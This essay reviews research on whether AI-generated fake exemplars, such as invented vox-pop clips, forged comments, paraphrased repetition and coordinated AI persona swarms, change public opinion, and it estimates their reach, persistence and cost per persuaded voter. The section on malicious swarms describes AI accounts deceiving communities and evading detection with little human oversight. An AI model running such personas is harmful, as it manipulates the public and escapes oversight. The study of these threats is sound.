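But more views don't always mean more viewers. Suppose a page posts 100 clips with 100,000 views each in a country of 27 million people, about the population of Australia. If the views are spread at random, about 31% of people will see at least one clip. If 1% of people account for 70% of the views, as they did for Russian posts on Twitter in 2016, only about 12% will see one. That 1%, who probably agree with the clips already, will see an average of 26 each.

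Journalists can spread a fake beyond that group. *Vox Twitterati* points out that reporters who use tweets as vox pops can cherry-pick them, intentionally or not. The more fakes there are, the more likely a reporter looking for a particular opinion is to find a fake that expresses it.

### Seeing several cases

Experiments with several cases have mostly varied the mix of cases rather than the number. The farm experiment did this, and so did an earlier one by Zillmann, Perkins and Sundar (1992), which *What Vox Pops Say and How That Matters* describes. Participants in the earlier experiment read an article that said a third of the people on a certain diet had regained weight. In one version, all the dieters featured in the article had regained weight, and in the others, half or a third of them had. Readers forgot the statistic and relied on the featured dieters.

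If people judge how common something is by the share of cases they can remember, each extra fake case shifts their estimate less. Suppose someone remembers ten benefit claimants, two of whom cheated. Adding ten fake cheats raises the share from 20% to 60%, but another ten raise it only to 73%.

The number of cases could also matter in itself. Zerback and Fawzi (2017), in *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence?*, suggest that repeated exposure makes cases easier to recall and gives people more of them to remember. Repetition also tends to make a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

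Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether AI could help a campaign repeat its messages without the repetition being obvious. They used messages from two real American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election had been stolen and the other that elites had used Covid to gain money and power. The 1,200 participants looked at posts on each topic. For two of the three groups, seven out of ten posts repeated a campaign message, either word for word or paraphrased by ChatGPT.

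Neither paraphrases nor word-for-word copies clearly increased belief. Paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.29. Republicans responded more than Democrats, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Word-for-word copies made people 0.19 points less willing to share a post, perhaps because the repetition bored them or felt manipulative, while paraphrases caused no clear drop. Any advantage of AI was therefore mostly in avoiding that drop, and even this is uncertain, because willingness to share did not differ significantly between paraphrases and copies.

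The experiment may understate what a real campaign could do. Most participants already disbelieved these well-known claims, and they saw all the posts on a topic at once, though earlier research suggests repetition works better when spread out. The experiment also tested repeated claims rather than individual cases. Ten people who each describe a different fraud seem to provide more evidence than ten versions of one sentence.

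### Looking like a majority

Agreement among strangers is good evidence of public opinion if the strangers are independent. In a country evenly split over immigration, the chance that ten randomly chosen passers-by all complain about it is about 1 in 1,000, so ten complaints in a row would suggest that most people feel the same way. Two in a row would be much weaker evidence, because that would happen a quarter of the time. But if one person wrote the scripts for all ten complaints, the other nine add no evidence beyond the first.

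People who make fake interviews hide that the interviews share a source. On the Aussie Updates page, Lee found logos copied from different broadcasters, which make the complaints seem to come from separate news teams as well as separate people.

A single comment can change people's idea of what others think. *Do third-person perceptions amplify exemplification effects?* reports a small experiment with 112 students and one comment about a university course. By the researchers' measure, whether the comment was positive or negative explained 71% of the variation in how popular students thought the professor was and 36% of the variation in their own opinions. The commenter also mentioned what 13 other students thought, but this explained only 11% of the variation in perceived popularity.

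These effects are very large, but they come from an unusual situation. The students had almost no other information, and the topic was a professor's teaching rather than a policy issue. The researchers had also pretested nine versions of the material and chosen the one whose effect on perceived opinion differed most from its effect on students' own opinions.

Zerback and Fawzi studied a policy that people already knew about. They showed 364 Germans a 35-second video of a young immigrant bullying a German child, followed by a Facebook discussion about whether to expel violent immigrants. The discussion had either two or ten comments, which were all in favour, all against or evenly split. A control group saw only the video. Participants then estimated how many Germans, and how many German internet users, supported expulsion.

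Two comments made no detectable difference, whichever side they took. Ten comments did, as the table shows.

| What people saw after the video | Estimated support among Germans | Estimated support among German internet users |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | 59.6% | 57.5% |
| Ten comments for expulsion | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Ten comments against expulsion | 44.3% | 39.3% |

Ten comments against expulsion greatly lowered people's estimates of public support for it, but ten comments in favour did not raise the estimates above those of people who saw only the video. Zerback and Fawzi suggest that the video alone led people to expect high support. If so, someone who posts a fake clip of a menacing migrant gains little by adding fake comments that agree with it, while opponents' comments could undo much of the clip's effect on perceived public opinion. This conclusion is tentative because each group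 had about 50 people and no group saw neither the video nor the comments.

A false majority can become partly real if it silences people who disagree. Among supporters of expulsion, 45% were willing to post a comment after seeing comments that agreed with them, compared with 21% after seeing comments that opposed them. This difference was not statistically significant, and opponents of expulsion showed no such pattern.

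In the experiment by Dash and colleagues, paraphrased posts raised perceived agreement with a campaign's broad claim by 1.7 points compared with the control group, and word-for-word copies raised it by 1.2 points. Only the result for paraphrases was statistically significant, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. So there is some evidence that AI-written repetition can create an impression of consensus, but little evidence that it does so better than word-for-word copies.

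An impression of consensus could in turn change what people want. In *Science by social media*, Americans read a blog post that accepted or rejected mainstream climate science, followed by ten comments from ten invented people who all took the same side. The researchers concluded that perceived social consensus influenced attitudes to climate change. Every thread had ten comments, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether three would have had as much effect.

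### Forged comments and advance warnings

Astroturfing means faking grassroots support, although *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what the term covers. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) exposed 2,353 people to pro-Russian astroturfing comments and tested the effects on their political opinions and how certain they were of them. According to EU vs Disinfo, which tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation, research by Zerback and Töpfl shows that forged comments can change people's political opinions.

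The University of Passau's *New article published* describes related work by Zerback and Töpfl on topics such as Syria and the manipulation of the 2016 US election. A few forged comments were enough to bias readers' idea of what the public thought. This seems to conflict with the German experiment, in which two comments had no effect, but Germans had heard a lot about violent immigrants and probably had some idea of what others thought. Zerback and Fawzi themselves expected comments to have more influence on new issues.

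Zerback and Töpfl tested three kinds of advance warning. Only the kind that refuted the same argument the comments went on to make worked, and its protection was short-lived. AI makes this approach harder to use, because a campaigner can produce new arguments faster than anyone can refute them in advance. *Protecting Against Disinformation* (Boman, 2023) reports a more hopeful result. In an experiment with 534 people about fake grassroots attacks in public relations, advance warnings worked better than no response.

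### How much each extra case adds

No known study has measured how opinions change as people see one, five or fifty synthetic exemplars (a dose-response curve). The German experiment comes closest, but it tested only two doses, so it can't show whether comments start to matter at three or at nine. Dash and colleagues kept the number of repetitions fixed and recommended that later research vary it.

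Research on majorities also leaves open how influence changes with the number of voices. *Majority rules*, a review of how people combine other people's opinions, describes two opposing theories and finds no decisive evidence for either. If minorities have more influence than their size warrants, a few fake voices can have a large effect, and the hundredth adds almost nothing. If people follow majorities out of proportion to their size, fakes matter most when they turn a minority into a majority, for example by raising one side from 45% to 55% of the comments in a thread.

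It isn't clear whether to count cases or airtime. Perry and Gonzenbach (1997) made a television news item with vox pops. According to *What Vox Pops Say and How That Matters*, they found that viewers in the control condition moved towards the statements with the most airtime. One long interview might therefore outweigh several short ones.

To measure how opinion changes with the number of fake clips, researchers could randomly assign people to see 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of them among their usual posts. They would also need to vary the number of real cases to tell whether people responded to the number of fakes or to their share of all cases. A test comparing real and generated passers-by would need about 1,600 people per group. With groups of that size, this experiment would take 9,600 participants before varying the number of real cases.

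### Coordinated AI personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns of swarms of AI-controlled accounts, a more ambitious operation than a page of clips. The accounts keep their identities and memories, work towards a shared goal but vary their wording, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. One operator could run thousands of them. They could join separate communities, like each other's posts and create a "synthetic consensus" in which people who normally disagree seem to agree.

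Such a persona could be a more convincing exemplar than a stranger in a 20-second clip. For example, an invented claimant could spend a year talking about her garden in a local group before saying that the benefit system is easy to cheat. People would then hear the story from someone they thought they knew.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and cite no experiment that measures a swarm's effect on policy attitudes. They acknowledge that the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions, but argue that AI could overcome the cost and speed limits of human operators. Removing those limits would make such a campaign more effective only if they were the reason the 2016 campaign failed. Cheaper posts would not have reached beyond the small group of users who were exposed to it, though personas that won followers in many communities might have.

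Attention is still limited, and ranking systems choose which posts people see. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI posts fill people's feeds, users and algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Most accounts in a swarm would then have almost no audience. Platforms have mixed incentives to limit the swarm's reach. Fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that earn them money, but a feed that drives real users away is bad for business.

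The objection that repetition bores people or makes them suspicious applies well to accounts that copy and paste, but less well to a swarm that never uses the same sentence twice. Software may not catch such a swarm either. When Dash and colleagues ran five AI-text detectors on the election messages, the detectors' average accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

### When both sides supply cases

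Rivals can flood people's feeds too, as the competing fake interviews about Sara Duterte's impeachment show. Their cases can offset each other without bringing people back to the truth. In the earlier example, a person remembered ten claimants, two of them cheats, and then saw ten fake cheats. If the other side adds ten honest claimants, the share of cheats falls from 60% to 40%, still twice the original 20%. As both sides add equal numbers of cases, the share approaches 50%. If the true fraud rate is 2%, a 50% share favours the side that exaggerates fraud.

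The balanced article in the farm experiment misled readers in a similar but milder way. Balanced articles can also distort readers' views of what experts think. Koehler (2016) describes research in which people who read balanced articles about a disputed link saw more disagreement and less certainty among experts than people who read one-sided articles.

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because outrage spreads further than civil argument and honest campaigners won't impersonate people. They assume that only one side is willing to deceive, but fakes about immigration come from both sides.

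Opposing cases can offset each other only for people who see both. If ranking systems show one viewer only benefit cheats and another only desperate pensioners, the two viewers' opinions may move in opposite directions. Average support for benefit cuts could stay the same, and a survey that reported only the average would not show the change.

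## How long the effect lasts and how large it could be

Most persuasion experiments measure people's opinions within minutes of a message, but a vote or a budget decision may be weeks away. An effect that disappears overnight will influence neither, so it matters how quickly people forget an exemplar and how far their opinions revert when they do.

### Memory for stories and statistics

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) measured how fast stories and statistics lose their influence. Participants were told about three hypothetical products and estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each would be positive. With no further information, the best guess was 50%. Participants also got a statistic about one product, a story about another, and nothing more about the third. A statistic might be that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive.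 A story gave one reviewer's verdict and six or seven sentences about the experience behind it, such as a man called Justin getting stale fish and a rude waiter at a restaurant.

Participants could win $30 for accurate guesses. A day later, 985 of them guessed again. The table shows how far each kind of information moved their guesses away from 50% in the direction it supported.

| Information | Effect at once (pp) | Effect a day later (pp) | Correctly recalled its type and direction |
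|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 | 5.6 | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 | 12.3 | 61% |

The statistics lost 73% of their effect in a day, while the stories lost about a third (32% in the published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, 2024). The stories had a slightly smaller effect at first but more than twice the effect a day later. The gap arose because so many people forgot the statistic altogether. Among people who remembered what they had read, the two kinds of information held up about equally well.

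Graeber and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which similar memories make each other harder to recall. Fractions are easy to confuse with one another, while the story about Justin has details that set it apart. As they expected, the gap between stories and statistics grew when they raised the number of products from one to three and then to six. The effect of statistics lasted longer when people had to imagine a typical review to go with them, and the effect of stories faded faster when the stories resembled each other.

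That last result probably doesn't apply to someone who posts a hundred similar clips of benefit cheats, because participants had to remember which story belonged to which product. A viewer who mixes up two of the clips would still remember seeing benefit cheats.

The experiment is good evidence that a case's effect can last longer than a statistic's, but it covered only one day and beliefs about products, and participants knew they would need the information again. An older experiment, reported in *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change* (1994), had the opposite result. People read a message with either a story or statistics, in a vivid or a plain version, and the statistics persuaded them more. After 48 hours, neither kind of story had a detectable effect compared with a control group, while the vivid statistics still had one after a week. Interference could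 explain why the effect of vivid statistics lasted longest, since details make a statistic easier to tell from others, but it can't explain why the effect of the stories faded so quickly.

### Stories over weeks and months

In *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, Oschatz and Marker (2020) pooled 14 studies with longer follow-ups. Participants got one message, either narrative or non-narrative, and answered questions immediately and again 1 to 180 days later. Narratives were 0.14 SD more persuasive than non-narratives at first and 0.16 SD more persuasive later. For attitudes alone, the advantage was 0.17 SD at first and 0.19 SD later. For beliefs, there was no clear advantage at either point.

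These figures compare two messages, so they don't show how much of either effect remained. Oschatz and Marker conclude that both kinds of message fade together. But if both had lost half their effect, the advantage should have halved to 0.07 SD. A steady advantage implies that stories kept a larger share of their initial effect. Suppose a story begins with an effect of 0.44 SD and an argument with 0.30. If each loses 0.20, the gap is still 0.14, but the story has kept 55% of its effect and the argument only 33%.

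The data don't show which of these happened, because the 95% interval for the later advantage runs from 0.06 to 0.26 SD. Oschatz and Marker also found that the advantage shrank by 0.002 SD with each extra day. They describe this as close to zero, but over two months it adds up to 0.12 SD, which is most of the advantage. All but two of the studies were about health, so they are weak evidence about political stories.

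### AI messages after a month

The most useful follow-up data on cheap synthetic content come from the British experiments on political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again a month after they had either talked to GPT-4o or read a 200-word message it had written. The conversation's effect fell from 8.80 to 3.17 percentage points and the message's from 6.05 to 3.00, which narrowed the gap between them from 2.75 points to 0.17.

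Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested whether the effect of a three-minute video, which is closer to an exemplar, lasted. In the video, a teacher explains that he supports cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants because he has taught excellent students who couldn't afford to go. The researchers chose it because it had persuaded people strongly in earlier research. They measured support for three immigration policies on five-point scales, straight after the video and five weeks later, and did the same for people who had talked to a chatbot.

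The longest follow-up is from the experiments with debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months after their conversations.

| What people saw or did | Effect at once | Later effect | Delay | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a static AI message | 6.05 pp | 3.00 pp | 1 month | 50% |
| Talked to GPT-4o | 8.80 pp | 3.17 pp | 1 month | 36% |
| Watched the teacher's video | 0.35 scale points | 0.20 scale points | 5 weeks | 56% |
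| Talked to a chatbot about immigration | 0.36 scale points | 0.21 scale points | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Talked to an AI, debater experiments | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 5–10 months | 15% |
| Talked to a human persuader | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5–10 months | 5% |

It is therefore reasonable to guess that about half of a static message's effect remains after a month, though it could easily be less. On the single question about tuition, the rise in support after the teacher's video fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, which is under 40% of the initial rise. The estimate for the static AI message after a month is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.5 points, and that message made an argument rather than describing an individual case.

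If the result holds for exemplars, it matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for clips or chatbots. If both formats have the same effect a month later, clips are a much easier way to produce it, because people have to choose to talk to a chatbot, while a clip can start playing in their feed without their agreement. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot conversation on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for taking part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (under 1%) wrote at least two messages.

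A campaign can also renew a fading effect with new clips. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media decay quickly and accumulate over repeated exposures. Suppose each clip has the same effect and loses half of it every month. For someone who sees one clip a month, the combined effect will never exceed twice that of a single clip (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). For someone who sees one a week, it could reach about six times. Both figures assume that the tenth clip works as well as the first, which is doubtful.

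Corrections may not end the effect either. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) gave 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on a hypothetical company, either alone or with a short story that supported it. They then revealed whether the verdict was about that company or another one. A verdict about another company should have had no influence, but the verdict alone still moved people's guesses by about 1 percentage point, and the verdict with a story moved them by 4.2 points. This remaining effect disappeared when the researchers made the story neutral in tone. But they measured it straight away, so we don't know whether it would have lasted until the next day.

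### An estimate for a whole population

As with the vaccine stories on Facebook, the effect on public opinion depends on reach as well as persuasiveness, a point that *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes about digital content in general. A rough estimate for synthetic exemplars multiplies four quantities:

shift in average opinion = share of the public reached × immediate effect in a survey × share of that effect that survives in a real feed × share left after a month

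The third quantity is needed alongside the survey effect because participants pay attention to a message when a researcher asks them to, but people scrolling through a feed may not.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the public reached | 5% | 20% | 60% | Assumed |
| Immediate effect in a survey | 2 pp | 3 pp | 6 pp | Measured, but for other kinds of message |
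| Share that survives in a real feed | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed |
| Share left after a month | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Measured for a static AI argument |
| **Shift in average opinion** | **0.01 pp** | **0.15 pp** | **1.8 pp** | |

The assumptions about reach are generous for a single clip. An Australian clip with a million views has reached at most 4% of the country. Reaching 20% would take something as widely seen as the headline about the doctor who died after a Covid vaccine. The middle and high columns therefore describe a long campaign of many clips, or a fake that television news picks up.

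For the immediate effect, 2 to 3 pp is typical of the early AI messages on smoking and gun control. The high figure of 6 pp matches the effect of GPT-4o's static message and is close to half the gap between the Belgian clips that pushed viewers in opposite directions. None of these messages was a synthetic exemplar, so even this input is partly a guess.

The high result is 144 times the low one. Reach accounts for a factor of 12, survival in a real feed for a factor of 4 and the immediate effect for a factor of 3. Making the clips more persuasive would therefore change the result less than getting more people to watch them, which supports the sceptics' emphasis on attention. But this ranking depends on how wide the assumed ranges are, and the range for survival in a real feed is probably too narrow.

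The estimate also covers only policy attitudes. The Belgian vox pops moved people's perception of public opinion nearly twice as far as their own opinions. If synthetic ones did the same, the middle figure for perceived public opinion would be nearly 0.3 pp.

### What it costs to persuade someone

Chen and colleagues had to make the same adjustment from surveys to real life. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would survive if people saw the message as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

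All three columns of the estimate are more optimistic than that median. Using 14% in each column lowers the results to 0.007, 0.04 and 0.25 pp. Even the most optimistic expert's figure, 60%, would lower the high result from 1.8 to about 1.1 pp. A clip that people can scroll past should do worse than an advertisement they must watch. The experts' figures are opinions rather than measurements, though, and Chen and colleagues cite research in which experts were overconfident about what persuades people.

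The framework's main purpose was to compare what chatbots and advertisements cost per persuaded voter. It divides the cost of reaching one person by the chance of persuading that person for good, or at least for five weeks. Practitioners put the price of YouTube advertising in the 2024 election at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view. Chen and colleagues took a lasting survey effect of 5 percentage points and assumed that 1% of it would survive, leaving 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000. At 5 cents a view, that is $100 per persuaded voter. For chatbots, the cost was $48 to $74, depending on how the researchers recruited people to talk to the chatbots.

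Chatbots look cheaper here mainly because the calculation assumes that they keep all of their survey effect while advertisements keep only 1%, an imbalance that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If both kept 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and a chatbot $340 to $530. A fair share for chatbots is probably between 14% and 100%, since someone who has chosen to talk to one is at least paying attention.

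The same method gives an estimate for synthetic exemplars. If the immediate effect is 3 pp, the middle estimate, and 14% of it survives in the feed, and half of that lasts a month, the remaining shift is 0.21 pp. If opinions are spread evenly over the 0 to 100 scale, each 1 pp shift moves 1% of people across the midpoint, so 0.21 pp would move 210 of every 100,000 viewers across it.

Buying those 100,000 views at 5 cents each would cost the campaigner $5,000, or about $24 per person persuaded. It then makes no practical difference whether the clip cost $3 to generate or $26 with a human reader. Cheap production matters much more to a page that relies on free distribution. If one $3 clip in 200 spreads to 100,000 people and the rest reach almost no one, the page spends $600 to persuade 210 people, or about $3 each.

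That is very cheap compared with advertising, but whoever runs the page can't buy more of it at will, choose the week in which a clip takes off, or make sure that the viewers live where the vote is. A campaign with money can choose when its ads run and where they are shown. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million people. Chen and colleagues calculate that this would produce 21,000 extra votes, even assuming that only 1% of the effect survives.

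Opponents can buy views and generate clips too. If an opposing campaign is 80% as strong, it cancels 80% of the shift in average opinion. The high estimate then falls from 1.8 to 0.36 pp and the middle one from 0.15 to 0.03 pp. A strong opponent therefore reduces the effect by more than replacing a very persuasive clip with a mediocre one would. The 80% figure is also an assumption, and it fits a national argument about immigration better than an issue on which only one side campaigns.

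### When a small shift matters

A shift of 0.15 pp is too small for anyone to notice, including the campaigner who paid for the clips and the people trying to stop them. Assuming an SD of 25 on the 0 to 100 scale, a pollster would need to interview more than 400,000 people before the campaign and as many again afterwards to detect it reliably.

Such a shift would change the result of a referendum only if the vote was extremely close. If opinions are spread evenly, a shift of 0.15 pp moves 0.15% of voters to the other side, enough to raise that side from 49.85% to 50%. The high estimate of 1.8 pp would raise a side from 48.2% to 50%. On an issue like immigration, where many people hold strong views, fewer voters are near the midpoint, so fewer would cross it.

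The estimate allows a month for the effect to fade, but a clip that spreads in the last few days before a vote would keep most of its effect until polling day. The middle figure would then be closer to 0.3 pp. Fact-checkers and opponents would also have less time to respond.

Obscure issues are more promising for a campaigner because several inputs are higher. The experiment on satellite security suggests that people without a settled view are easier to persuade. In the experiments with debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 pp) than among those who knew more (5.4 pp). It is also easier to reach a large share of a small public. In a town of 20,000 people with a dispute over a hostel for asylum seekers, a post that 4,000 residents see reaches 20% of the town. If the post's invented case has an immediate effect of 6 pp and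 the other inputs stay at their middle values, average opinion in the town shifts by 0.3 pp. There may well be no opposing campaign to reduce this shift.

Most policy decisions don't involve a public vote. Legislators often judge public feeling from letters, emails and petitions, which come from the few people who care enough to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament by more than 10 percentage points. Across models and prompts, the effects on behaviour weren't correlated with the effects on attitudes. Conversations that taught people more changed their attitudes more but didn't make them more likely to act.

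Those were conversations, and a clip may have a much smaller effect. But if action and opinion respond to different things, an exemplar could prompt letters to a legislator without changing public opinion. If 15,000 people in a constituency of 75,000 see a clip about an invented patient harmed by an unlicensed clinic, and one viewer in a thousand writes to their representative, 15 letters arrive about a licensing rule that normally attracts none. All 15 writers may already have favoured stricter licensing, in which case a survey of the constituency would find no change in opinion.
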